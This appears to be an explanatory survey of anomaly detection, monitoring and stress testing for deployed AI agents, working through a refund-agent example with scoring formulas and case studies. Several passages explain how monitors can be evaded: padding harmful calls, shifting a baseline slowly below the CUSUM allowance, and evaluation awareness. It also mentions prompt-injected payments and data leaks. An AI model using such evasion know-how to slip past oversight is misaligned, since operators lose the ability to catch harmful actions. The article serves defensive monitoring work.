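# Behavioural anomaly detection and continuous stress testing for deployed AI agents

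## What anomalous behaviour means for an AI agent, and where the methods come from

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, query databases and make payments. Behavioural anomaly detection means watching a working agent for actions that depart from what it normally does or from what someone asked it to do. Continuous stress testing means repeatedly exposing the agent to faults, pressure or attack, before and after release, to find where it fails. Harmful actions by a well-built agent are likely to be rare, and both practices aim to help an operator catch them, or find the weakness behind them, early enough to prevent or limit harm.

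How much monitoring an agent needs depends on what it can do. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, written by researchers from industry, universities and civil society, lists three factors: the stakes of the agent's actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and how freely the agent can pick and combine tools. Its examples of irreversible actions are transferring money, deleting data and sending messages, some of which even a simple support agent does every day.

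### A refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent. A customer writes that her headphones arrived broken and asks for her money back. The agent looks up the order and finds that the headphones cost £60 and were delivered nine days ago. It reads the refund policy, which allows refunds on damaged goods for 30 days. It refunds £60 to the card she used and tells her.

A tool call is one action the agent takes on the outside world. This session has three: the lookup, the reading of the policy and the refund. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) splits each call into the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the agent passes to the tool (for the refund, an order number and an amount). The trajectory is the ordered record of the whole session: the task, then each step's reasoning, action and result.

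An agent chooses each action based on what has already happened in the session. *TraceAegis* (2025), which describes an anomaly detector for agents, represents this history as an alternating list of actions and the observations they returned, up to the step just finished. The £60 refund therefore depends on what the order database and the policy page returned. Anyone who can plant text in either place may be able to redirect the session, so *TraceAegis* lists tool responses, along with the user's prompt, as one of the two primary sources of anomalies.

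Detectors usually have access only to telemetry, the logs and traces that a running agent emits, and not to the full trajectory. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), a single-author draft of a common log format with no official status as a standard, gives a sample record of a payment. The record includes the agent's identifier, the time, the tool, the payee, the amount, a duration of 142 milliseconds and the outcome, "allowed". It does not include the agent's reasoning, so a detector that reads only such records cannot determine why the agent paid.

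An operator can use many past trajectories to build a baseline, a statistical description of the agent's normal behaviour. Some detectors compare new sessions with a baseline. Others are models that evaluate the agent's conduct directly. An action classifier checks each tool call before it runs and can block it, while a trajectory monitor evaluates the whole session so far.

### Unusual, forbidden, or gone wrong

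An anomaly is behaviour that departs from the baseline or from the assigned task. A violation is an action that a rule forbids. A failure is a task that went wrong. Any of these can occur without the other two, but writers on agents often use the terms interchangeably.

An anomaly can occur without a violation or a failure. For example, a customer writes in Icelandic, and the agent calls a translation tool that it has never used in a refund session. The call is permitted and the customer gets the right sum. A violation can also occur alone. The shop's rules might require the agent to confirm a customer's email address before it opens an order, but the agent has skipped this check in most sessions since launch. If today's customer is genuine and receives what the shop owes her, there is no failure, and the session is not anomalous because the baseline comes from sessions with the same omission.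 A failure can occur without an anomaly or a violation if the order database lists the headphones at £40 by mistake. The agent takes its usual permitted steps, and the customer receives £20 too little.

A detector that only compares sessions with the baseline might flag the Icelandic session, which is harmless, but cannot flag the other two. Sharif concedes more generally that this kind of monitoring cannot detect an agent whose behaviour is malicious but always within its baseline. A written rule would catch the skipped check without any statistics. Catching the short refund requires a person or another system to compare the result with the correct one.

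Research terminology blurs the distinction between these three things. *TrajAD* (2026) presents a detector of "trajectory anomalies" and justifies it by pointing to the errors that agents often make in intermediate steps. Those errors are failures, but frequent errors are statistically normal. Conversely, Partnership on AI defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that flags anomalies and then halts the agent or calls in a human. Neither usage is unreasonable, but readers need to check which of the three things the test's labels marked before they can interpret a detection score.

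### Single actions, contexts and sequences

Anomalies also differ in how much of the record a detector needs to find them. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of the field, distinguishes three types, all of which apply to the refund agent.

A point anomaly is a single item that stands out from all the others. If the shop's refunds run from £5 to £300, a refund of £6,000 is a point anomaly.

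A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its setting. A refund of £280 is ordinary for a tablet but very odd for a phone case. In Chandola and colleagues' terms, the product is a contextual attribute and the amount is a behavioural one. Their example is a shopper who spends 1,000 dollars every Christmas week, which is normal, and then spends the same amount in a week in July, which is anomalous. Someone has to choose the context beforehand, and a detector that never receives the product type will not flag the phone case refund.

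The remaining type in the survey is the collective anomaly. For an agent, whose actions come in order, "sequence anomaly" is a plainer name. It is an unusual combination of individually ordinary actions. For example, an agent might change the payout card on an account, issue a refund, and then change the card back. Support staff use all of these tools daily, but using them in that order within one session sends money to a stranger. An action classifier that checks one call at a time could approve every step.

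Chandola and colleagues observed in 2009 that the interesting anomalies in most applications are complex, but most research on algorithms had dealt with simple ones. This mismatch matters more for agents, because so much of what they do is a chain of permitted steps.

### How to describe a detector's mistakes

A session is "bad" if the agent should not have acted as it did, and acceptable otherwise. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable sessions that the detector flags. Recall is the share of bad sessions that it flags, and the miss rate is the share it misses. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are bad. These measures also apply to single actions.

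The base rate is the share of all sessions that are bad. It depends on the agent and its users, so improving the detector doesn't change it, but the detector's precision depends heavily on it. When bad sessions are very rare, a detector with a low false positive rate can still fill the queue with acceptable sessions. Chandola and colleagues made the same point about network intrusion detection, where a few per cent of false alarms among millions of records can overwhelm an analyst.

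Detection delay is the time between a bad action and when a person or monitor detects it. Flagging the £6,000 refund before the money leaves causes the shop a short pause, while flagging it a week later may cost the shop £6,000. Recall, as usually reported, would be the same in both cases.

### From intrusion detection to agents

The idea of a behavioural baseline dates from about 1987, when the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model of intrusion detection. Her model keeps a historical profile of each user, compares new log records with it, updates it as habits change, and flags whatever does not fit. Its appeal was that nobody had to know the attack in advance. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008) reports that critics often faulted such systems for high false positive rates, because user behaviour is erratic. Forrest and her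 colleagues' remedy was to monitor something that stays stable in legitimate use and that an attack disturbs.

They found it in programs. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, recorded system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. They ignored the arguments and the timing. Their method slides a short window along a trace of normal activity and notes which calls follow which, at a distance of one, two, up to $k$ positions. A new trace goes through the same window, and every pair missing from the database counts as a mismatch. For a trace of $L$ calls the largest possible number of mismatches is

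$$k\left(L - \frac{k+1}{2}\right).$$

In the worked example, with $k = 3$ and a trace of eight calls, replacing one call produces four mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22 per cent.

For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages generated more than 1.5 million system calls, but the database of normal behaviour for a window of six calls needed only about 1,500 entries. Normal runs of other programs differed from this database by roughly 5 to 32 per cent. Successful attacks on sendmail differed less, with abnormal sequences making up between 0.3 and 5.3 per cent of the trace at the longest window tested. At that window, a mail-forwarding loop caused by a configuration fault rather than an attack scored 2.3 per cent, while one of the real break-ins scored 0.3 per cent. An operator who ranked alarms by this score alone would have placed the fault well above the intrusion. The first implementation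 also analysed its traces offline, so these figures do not show whether the method could catch an attack under way.

Forrest and colleagues listed what the method would probably miss, including an intruder who uses another person's account. This gap matters for agents because a refund agent misled by hostile text in a customer's message keeps working under its own credentials and with its own tools, which looks more like a borrowed account than a hijacked program. David Wagner and Drew Dean then proposed attacks in which the attacker pads the harmful calls with others that have no effect, until the whole sequence matches the database. Forrest and colleagues replied that the attacker would need precise knowledge of the local baseline, and baselines varied a good deal. Only 29 per cent of the distinct sequences for a printing program at MIT also appeared in the profile for the same program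 at the University of New Mexico. This variation also makes a baseline from one site a poor guide to another.

Commercial security products meanwhile continued to profile people, under the name user behaviour analytics. They learn when each employee logs in, which systems she opens and how much data she moves, and raise an alert when she departs from her usual pattern. Sharif explicitly offers his draft as the equivalent for agents.

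### From broken servers to stress tests

Stress testing has a separate origin. For years, Netflix ran a service called Chaos Monkey that shut down live servers at random, so that engineers would design software to survive the loss. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned this practice into a method. The engineer picks a measure of the system's steady state, which at Netflix was the number of video streams users start each second, and predicts that a fault won't change it. The engineer then injects the fault for a small group of users. If the measure differs between this group and an untouched control group, the test has found a weakness.

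Fault injection applies directly to agents. The tester makes a tool fail, slow down or return wrong data and watches what the agent does next. The advice to repeat experiments also applies. Basiri and colleagues reasoned that confidence in an old result decays as engineers change the system, so experiments must run automatically and continuously. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) described a platform that also generates the experiments. Netflix insisted on testing in production because no copy fully reproduces the real system. For an agent that can spend money, operators have less risky options. Shadow running puts the agent on real inputs with its side effects blocked, and replay rebuilds a recorded session's environment and runs the agent in it again.

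Faults of this kind happen without intent. Tests for deliberate attacks are modelled on security red teaming, in which a team acts as the adversary, with the owner's permission, and tries whatever might work. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" side played the enemy. A red team can find an attack route that isn't on any list of faults, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

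### Where agents strain both traditions

The inventors of the system-call method thought it worked because "the code of most programs is static" and the calls sit at fixed places in it. An agent's actions are not fixed in this way. Given the same broken headphones twice, it may read the policy first one time and ask for a photograph first the next. *GraphACM* (2026), a method for measuring how consistently agents act, starts from the problem that repeated runs of one task begin in the same environment, but once they diverge, later actions take place under different conditions. Checking whether whole sequences match exactly does not help much, since one inserted action makes two runs count as different.

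*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* hypothesises that the order of tools repeats far more reliably across runs than the arguments do. If that holds, the easiest baseline to build would use the sequence of tool names, but it would miss the £6,000 refund, where that sequence is normal.

The loose link between how an agent works and what it achieves causes a different problem for stress tests. A chaos experiment tests whether one outcome measure holds steady. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that two agents can each resolve about a quarter of their tasks, one with a recognisable approach throughout and the other with varied approaches. A test that counts only resolved tasks would rate them equal. An agent may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and act differently as a result, which was not a concern when chaos experiments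 shut down servers.

Office workers' habits are not a useful baseline for agents either. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security vendor Exabeam, notes that activity at 3 am may be suspicious in an employee but means nothing in an agent, and that an agent can legitimately contact dozens of services within seconds. The piece also calls humans "creatures of habit", which is hard to reconcile with the old complaint that users are erratic, so the contrast with agents is probably less clear than the piece suggests. The difference in speed is firmer. Sharif estimates that agents generate events at ten to a thousand times the rate of human users, but gives no data to support the range. Even a tenfold increase would leave a person less time to read an alert and intervene.

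Drift is a lasting change in normal behaviour. People change their habits gradually, so Denning's profiles could keep up. An agent's behaviour may change overnight when an operator replaces its model or rewrites its instructions, leaving a baseline that describes the previous version. Sharif proposes that operators log every model change as a signed event, so that an abrupt shift without one is suspect. This separates authorised changes from unauthorised ones, but it doesn't show whether the new behaviour is acceptable. The operator also has no baseline for the new version until enough new sessions accumulate.

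## Recording what an agent does and scoring departures from its baseline

The operator logs what the agent does in each session. Software turns each session's records into a row of numbers (its features), fits a baseline to the features of past sessions, and scores each new session by its distance from that baseline. Later stages cannot recover information that an earlier stage left out, so if the log omits refund amounts, no scoring method can flag a £6,000 refund for its size.

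### What the log contains

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a common format for the records that running software emits. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define a record, called a span, for each operation, such as a call to the model or to a tool. A span can include the agent's identifier and version, a conversation identifier that links the steps of one session, the model's name, the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and an error type if the operation failed. Every span also has a start and end time.

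Honeycomb, a vendor of monitoring software, publishes sample code that records a support agent's tool call. The code opens a span, records the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool, and records either the result or the kind of error. For the broken headphones, the log would hold the order number and the £60.

Much of this logging is optional, and a developer who accepts the defaults gets a log without the agent's instructions or the messages it receives. The format is also still changing. In May, the database vendor Greptime (2026) described its status as "Development" and listed a recent version that replaced one field name with another. A detector that reads the old field will get no data from it after the upgrade.

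The format is weakest on identity. The company TinyFish points out that the format's fields show which software ran, but not who authorised the agent to act or within what limits. An investigator who finds a strange refund needs all of this information.

Gaps in the log are also a problem, because an agent whose records are missing looks inactive. Sharif proposes giving every event a sequence number and a cryptographic hash of the previous event, so that deleting a record leaves a visible break. Failed calls should be logged too, because a log of only successful calls would miss an agent that keeps trying a tool it isn't allowed to use.

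### Turning records into features

*The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, Sharad's blog post for the security vendor Splunk, lists the usual kinds of feature: frequency, rarity, velocity, sequence and drift from the baseline. For the refund agent, the first four could be the number of tool calls in a session, how rarely past sessions used the same tool, the number of calls per minute, and how common the order of the calls was.

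One feature in Sharif's draft is the concentration of payments among recipients, measured by the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the recipients' squared shares. Ten equal refunds give an index of $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$ if they go to ten different cards and 1 if they all go to a single card, although each refund could look normal by itself.

It is harder to decide whether to keep the text of arguments and results, because it often contains customers' data. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measures how much worse a detector performs without that text. The main dataset has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, in which an adversary altered a tool's inputs, its outputs or both. One version of the detector received only metadata (the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the response), and another received a numerical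 encoding of the text. The paper compares them by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked session scores higher than a random normal one, where guessing would give 0.5. The version with only metadata reached 0.64, and the version with the encoded text reached 0.89.

Both figures come from tasks absent from the detector's training data. When Zavrak split the sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, the metadata version's score rose to 0.90, apparently because it had learned which tools belong to which task. An operator reading a vendor's score should therefore find out how the vendor split the data.

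The advantage of content over metadata may be smaller than this test suggests. Eight models produced the normal sessions, but the attacks all targeted one model, so a detector that reads text could gain from recognising patterns in that model's text. Zavrak's detectors also learned from labelled attacks, which a baseline built from normal sessions doesn't have. The test also used little metadata. The number of rows a query returned is metadata too, and it may be all a detector needs to catch bulk copying of customer records.

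### Fitting the baseline

*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, part of AWS's guidance for operators, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent. The data should cover speed, errors and behaviour, including how many rounds of reasoning a task takes, how often the agent picks each tool and how often it hands over to a person. After that, the baseline should roll forward, with weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at launch will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It gives no error rates to support these periods.

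Sharif's draft requires the software to score behaviour against two baselines, one covering the last 24 hours and the other the last 90 days. Each baseline records at least the event rate, the mix of event types, the variety of tools, the cost per task and the concentration of payments. The deviation score combines several such components into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest deviation seen during the baseline period. An event slightly more unusual than anything in the baseline therefore gets the same score, 1, as an event a hundred times more unusual.

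The draft gives a worked example but no test results. A shopping agent normally produces eight events a minute and pays around 40 dollars at a time. Injected text then makes it attempt 15 payments of 5,000 dollars each to a new recipient in 30 seconds. The event rate, the recipient and the payment route all depart from the baseline, and the recommended response is to suspend the agent. The payments would total 75,000 dollars, but the example doesn't show how many would go through before the alarm.

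A new agent has no history to compare its behaviour with. *agentnorm*, a small open-source monitoring library, includes its developer's measurements of this problem. Detectors fitted on one population of agents flagged every harmless run of an agent they had not seen before. The main cause was a detector that flags unfamiliar tools, since all of the new agent's tools were unfamiliar. A detector of data volume, which drew on the whole population of agents, flagged none of these runs.

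The developer's remedy pools data volumes across agents, since these are roughly comparable. It switches off the detector for calls per run while an agent is new, because three calls may be normal for one agent and forty for another. The false alarms stopped, but in a simulation the library then missed all 1,000 runs in which a new version made bursts of repeated calls or a few extra calls.

Checking whose data an agent accesses requires no history of the agent's behaviour. In the developer's own system, this check found that an agent working for one customer had returned another customer's data, because the model could set the customer as a parameter.

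Borrowing baselines from similar agents, which Sharif calls a peer group, also helps if somebody slowly corrupts one agent's baseline, because its peers' baselines remain as a reference. This only works if the peers do similar work and whatever corrupted that baseline has not reached theirs.

### Scoring a single step

The simplest sequence baseline counts which tool follows which. Suppose the shop has 1,000 recorded steps that came directly after "look up order". Of these, 700 were "read policy", 280 were "refund", 20 were another look-up, and none was "export customer list". Dividing by 1,000 would give the export a probability of exactly zero and an infinite surprise, so a single harmless new step would drown out everything else. Add-one smoothing adds one to each of the four counts, which makes the total 1,004:

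$$P = \frac{\text{count} + 1}{1000 + 4}, \qquad \text{surprise} = -\ln P.$$

| Step after "look up order" | Count | Smoothed probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read policy | 700 | 0.698 | 0.36 |
| Refund | 280 | 0.280 | 1.27 |
| Look up order again | 20 | 0.021 | 3.87 |
| Export customer list | 0 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The export's score is far from the others, and software can compute it before the tool runs. The refund scores 1.27 regardless of its amount.

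The export's score also depends on how much history the agent has. After ten recorded steps instead of 1,000, the export's smoothed probability is 1/14 and its surprise is only 2.6, which is lower than the established agent's score for repeating a look-up. A fixed threshold between 4 and 6 would catch the export in the established agent but miss it in the new one.

Scoring each step given only the one before it can also miss unusual longer sequences. An agent might change a payout card, issue a refund and change the card back, and each consecutive pair of steps may be quite common. Conditioning on the last three steps would help, but with 50 tools there are 125,000 possible three-step histories, and most would never occur in the log. Trained sequence models are one way to address this problem.

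### Scoring a whole session

An operator usually wants one score per session, but averaging the surprises can hide a harmful step among ordinary ones. A session of twenty transitions, nineteen of them as ordinary as reading the policy and one an export, has an average surprise of 0.69. A short, harmless session that goes straight from look-up to refund averages 1.27, so it ranks as more unusual. Attackers exploit the same effect when they pad harmful system calls with idle ones. Using the largest surprise instead of the average fixes this, but long sessions then raise more false alarms. If 2 per cent of steps are repeated look-ups, a session of twenty steps has about a one in three chance of containing at least one.

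Other methods, such as the isolation forest, score all of a session's features together. An isolation forest relies on odd points being easy to separate from the rest. The algorithm draws a random sample of past sessions, picks a feature at random, and divides the sample at a random cut between that feature's lowest and highest values. It repeats this on each part until every session is alone, then builds many more trees the same way. Odd sessions take fewer cuts to isolate than ordinary ones. If $\bar{h}$ is a session's average number of cuts across the trees and $c$ is the average expected for a sample of that size (about 10.2 for 256 sessions), the score is $2^{-\bar{h}/c}$. An average session scores 0.5, and one that needs only four cuts scores 0.76. The method needs no labels and runs fast, and *Towards Generalizable Context-aware Anomaly Detection* (2025) includes it among the lightweight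 baselines for cloud logs. But the cuts all fall within the range of the sample, so a new session with an export slightly larger than any before gets the same score as one with an export a thousand times larger.

A distance score doesn't have that ceiling. For one feature, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean, $z = (x - \mu)/\sigma$. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis* gives the example of a fictitious employee whose account reads 99 rows a day on average, with a standard deviation of 36.44. A day with 4,151 rows has a $z$ of about 111. For several features, the Mahalanobis distance combines the deviations and corrects for features that normally rise together, such as rows read and minutes spent. Distance scores become less sensitive when a few legitimate sessions are enormous, because those sessions inflate $\sigma$. In *agentnorm*'s simulated data, which had this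 property, the developer set thresholds to flag about 1 per cent of normal runs. A result 100 times its usual size then raised an alarm 69 per cent of the time. A result ten times its usual size did so only 5 per cent of the time, so a theft of 500 customer records would usually go undetected if the agent normally returned 50.

### Drift and the cumulative-sum test

All of these scores judge one session at a time, and a lasting change may be too small to show in any one of them. The cumulative-sum test adds up small excesses. Let $x$ be a session's score in standard deviations above the normal mean. After each session the test updates a running sum $S$, which starts at zero:

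$$S = \max(0,\; S + x - k), \qquad \text{with an alarm when } S > h.$$

The allowance $k$ keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. The floor at zero keeps $S$ from going negative during a long quiet period, which would delay detection of a later change. With $k = 0.5$, $h = 4$ and scores steadily 1.5 standard deviations above normal, $S$ rises from 0 by 1 each session and triggers the alarm at the fifth, when it first exceeds $h$. A rule that flags only single sessions above three standard deviations would miss all five.

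Settings this sensitive also cause false alarms, about one every 340 sessions if normal scores are independent and follow a bell curve. A shop with 1,000 refund conversations a day would get about three a day. Raising $h$ to 5 reduces that to about one a day and delays the true alarm by one session.

Operators who skip such a test and keep checking the share of flagged sessions can get many false alarms. In *agentnorm*'s simulations, an ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level, repeated after every run, raised a false alarm in 35 per cent of streams of 10,000 unchanged runs. A test designed for continuous checking did so in only 3 per cent, but it was slow to detect real changes. When the share of flagged runs doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, the median delay was 879 runs if the change came after 100 clean runs, and 2,724 if it came after 5,000. The delay grew because the earlier clean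 runs counted as evidence against a change. The cumulative-sum test avoids this by not letting its score fall below zero.

A harmless model update can set off the cumulative-sum test. Suppose the shop installs a new model that always looks up the order a second time before it issues a refund. Customers get the correct refunds, but the extra look-ups raise the typical session's score by 1.5 standard deviations, and the alarm goes off at the fifth session. If the operator resets the sum but keeps the old baseline, the alarm goes off again five sessions later.

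AWS advises showing deployments and anomalies on the same dashboard so that staff can see what caused an anomaly. *agentnorm* instead starts a new baseline for each version of an agent. Its developer claims, without data, that versions change weekly. At that rate, an operator who restarted the baseline with each version and used AWS's baseline period of two to four weeks would never finish one.

A provider can update a hosted model without notice and keep its name, so the change doesn't appear in the log. *agentnorm* checks for this by resending a fixed set of prompts at intervals and comparing the style of the new answers with the old. With 20 prompts, it distinguished Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 from Amazon's Nova Lite in 96 per cent of trials, but Nova Lite from the related Nova Pro in only 59 per cent. A minor update to a single model would probably be even harder to detect.

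Slow change is the opposite problem. Suppose the refund agent reads 100 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and the number rises by half a record a day. The operator compares each day with the mean of the previous seven. That mean lags four days behind, so each day is only two records, or 0.1 standard deviations, above it. This is less than the allowance of 0.5, so $S$ stays at zero apart from random variation. A year later the agent reads about 280 records a day, and that counts as normal against the baseline. Random variation will produce an occasional alarm, but it would look like any other false alarm. If the baseline were frozen at the start, the same test would raise an alarm on day 38.

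Sharif's 90-day baseline is a compromise between the two. Its mean lags about 45 days behind, so in this example each day's count is about 1.1 standard deviations above it, which is enough to trigger the test within a week or so of the window filling up. The draft also treats a growing gap between the short and long baselines as a warning in itself, because an attacker might deliberately shift the agent's behaviour gradually. A slow enough attacker still escapes detection, since with these numbers a daily count that grows by less than about 0.2 records each day stays within the allowance, and the increase could reach some 80 extra records a day after a year.

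### Thirty alerts a day at Salesforce

Salesforce applies these methods to Agentforce, its platform for customers to build their own agents. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026), a conference talk by two of the company's security data scientists, described a pilot system that reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts. An unsigned summary of the transcript, with the same title, puts the number of daily active agents at more than 12,000.

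Salesforce does not read the prompts, which belong to customers, so the detector uses execution data: how many database calls a session makes, what share of the data it reads, how rarely agents access a given column, and whether a field holds personal information. These measures are much more useful for detecting data theft than Zavrak's metadata was. They are probably of little use when hostile text causes an agent to send one wrong but ordinary-looking message.

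The team scored the complexity of database queries, on the theory that thieves write complicated ones. This feature failed because the agents write the queries themselves, so the score mostly reflected how a customer had designed the agent. The early logs were also inadequate because they did not link events to a user and an agent. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026), the abstract of a separate talk about a proof of concept, also mentions log gaps and attribution among the difficulties. That project computed more than 30 features and used k-means to sort agents into clusters and find those that deviate.

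The system in the joint talk measures how many standard deviations each session is from three rolling baselines, one each for the user, the agent and the customer's organisation, and combines the results. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, from the same site as the transcript summary, describes a deviation on all three as nearly impossible by chance. That would be true if the three scores were independent, but a single large, legitimate export can raise all of them.

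The speakers advised security teams to expect noisy alerts for a new agent's first 14 days, which is also the lower end of AWS's range. No published study has established how long the warm-up should be for different kinds of agent.

Fewer than 30 alerts a day is a manageable workload, but it does not show that the system misses little. Any detector produces fewer alerts if its owner raises the threshold, and the speakers recommended tuning the detector until it gave the desired number. If 50 sessions a day were abusive, the 30 alerts might include 30 of them or none. Neither summary of the talk gives a recall figure. Precision was also not yet known, because the team was still marking past alerts as right or wrong. The team also planned to have a red team attack the platform in a controlled environment, which could provide an estimate of recall, at least for the attacks the red team thinks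 of.

The pilot processes sessions in batches, with a delay of 12 to 24 hours. At the time of the talk, Salesforce planned to score sessions while they run and to stop the most extreme ones automatically. Its guidance for log analysts leaves real-time blocking to fixed rules, such as a limit on how much data a user can view. Without such a rule, an agent that copies a customer list at 9 a.m. will not appear in the queue before 9 p.m., and staff can then revoke its access and work out what it took.

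## Models trained to recognise faulty action sequences

Most sequences of several steps never appear in an agent's log, so counting which tool follows which is not enough to catch a theft like the switched payout card. Researchers have trained neural networks on thousands of recorded sessions to assess sequences that are not in those recordings.

### What an average loses

These detectors first turn each step into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for steps with similar meanings. The simplest way to describe a whole session is to average its vectors, but this dilutes a bad step, much as averaging surprise scores does. If the session has $n$ steps and one of them lies a distance $d$ from the step that belonged there, the average moves by only $d/n$. In a session of twelve steps, a bad step 6 units out of place moves the average by half a unit. Two harmless sessions can differ by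 more than that just because the customers wanted different things. The average also doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so it is the same whether a card change comes before or after a refund.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, tested three standard detectors on averages of this kind. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An isolation forest reached 0.53. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal examples, reached 0.55. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, reached 0.69. The test data held 836 faulty sessions and 1,000 valid ones, so a detector that flagged every session would have scored about 0.63, above the first two models and only slightly below the third.

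Averaging is probably only part of the problem, though. Zavrak gave tree-based classifiers both the average and the maximum of each number across a session's steps, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.975 on unseen tasks. The maximum preserves an extreme step that the average would dilute. The classifiers also learned from labelled attacks, which Advani's three detectors didn't have.

### Checking a plan against its task

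Advani's own model, Trajectory Guard, has two halves, called towers. The task tower is a small network that turns the text of the task into 128 numbers. The trajectory tower reads the steps one at a time and updates a running summary, also 128 numbers long, after each one. Each update builds on the previous summary, so the final summary depends on the order of the steps. Another network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original steps from the final summary.

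Training on 5,752 valid sessions serves two goals. The contrastive loss concerns whether a plan fits its task. It pulls each task towards its own plan and away from plans that belong to other tasks. If $t$ is the task's vector, $p$ its own plan, $q$ another task's plan and $d$ the distance between two vectors, the loss is

$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = \max\bigl(0,\; d(t,p) - d(t,q) + 1\bigr).$$

Suppose a refund task lies 0.4 from its own plan and 1.1 from a plan for renewing a phone contract. The wrong plan is 0.7 further away than the right one, which is 0.3 short of the required margin of 1, so the loss is 0.3. Training keeps adjusting the distances until the gap is at least 1.

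The reconstruction loss concerns whether the plan is well formed. It is the mean squared difference between the real steps and the decoder's version of them. The decoder learns only from valid sessions, so it should rebuild a familiar sequence accurately and a strange one badly. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{reconstruction}}.$$

On validation data, the contrastive loss alone gave an F1 of 0.82, the reconstruction loss alone gave 0.75, and the two together gave 0.92.

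For the test, OpenAI's GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into valid sessions. In one example, it added a search for new apps and a check for mast maintenance to a telecoms session that checks roaming charges and upgrades a phone. Trajectory Guard again scored 0.92. It raised false alarms on about 5 per cent of the valid sessions, which lowers F1 only slightly when almost half the test sessions are faulty.

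Advani also compared Trajectory Guard with language models acting as judges. Trajectory Guard took 32 milliseconds per session on a graphics processor, while the three commercial judges took 557 to 735. But Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 scored higher, at 0.95, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini matched Trajectory Guard at 0.92. Both judges date from 2024, so the comparison probably understates what a current judge could do. A customer waiting for a refund would hardly notice an extra half second, so the speed matters most for agents that make many calls in quick succession.

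Trajectory Guard performs worse on longer sessions, with F1 falling from 0.96 for sessions of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of eleven or more. Advani attributes this to the fixed summary of 128 numbers, which cannot hold a long session, so the decoder rebuilds even valid ones badly and raises false alarms. Part of the main score may therefore come from length, because GPT-5 made sessions faulty by adding steps, which left them longer than their originals.

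Advani tested Trajectory Guard on sessions from two outside datasets, but neither test set included a normal session. One contained 3,802 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval, the security benchmark behind Zavrak's main dataset. The other contained 184 logs from Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Trajectory Guard's recall was 0.86 on the first and 0.92 on the second. A detector that flagged everything would have scored 1.00 on both. RAS-Eval does have normal sessions, which Zavrak used, so Advani could have measured a false positive rate there.

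It is also unclear how well the method suits an agent that chooses each step as it goes. Trajectory Guard scores a complete list of steps, and a refund agent working this way has no complete list until it has issued the refund. An operator could score the partial list after each step, but Advani's tests used complete sequences.

### Naming the first faulty step

An alarm is more useful if it identifies where the session went wrong, because the operator can then return the agent to the step before the error. *TrajAD* defines the task as detecting whether a trajectory is anomalous and, if so, locating the first faulty step.

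Few datasets mark that step, so the researchers made one, TrajBench, using a method they call perturb-and-complete. They start with a valid trajectory from AgentBank, a public collection of successful agent runs, and corrupt one step, usually near the middle. A language model then writes the rest of the session as if the agent had made that error. Because the researchers chose the faulty step, nobody has to label it. The dataset pairs 31,742 faulty trajectories with their originals and covers 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated household work.

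The faults come in three types, in roughly equal numbers. In a task failure, the agent reasons wrongly or makes a wrong call, such as refunding another customer's order. In process inefficiency, the agent gets the right result but takes redundant steps, such as looking up the same order three times. In unwarranted continuation, the agent carries on when the task is finished or impossible, so a refund agent could pay twice. A model that scores well on TrajBench is therefore detecting many faults that would only waste an operator's time.

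The detector is Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on this data. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty sessions, was 81.8 per cent. The best model without this fine-tuning reached 70.4 per cent.

The gap was much wider for identifying the faulty step. The trained detector succeeded 53.8 per cent of the time, while no untrained model reached 10 per cent. A correct answer had to give the right step number and a description that at least loosely matched the faulty step. The researchers required the description because models had scored as high as about 71.5 per cent on the step number alone, often by guessing.

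The untrained models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so this comparison is weak evidence about the much larger models that an operator could use as judges. The detector identified the right step 61.0 per cent of the time when trained on 50,000 examples, but only 53.8 per cent when trained on the full set of about 60,000. The paper attributes the drop to interference between different kinds of data.

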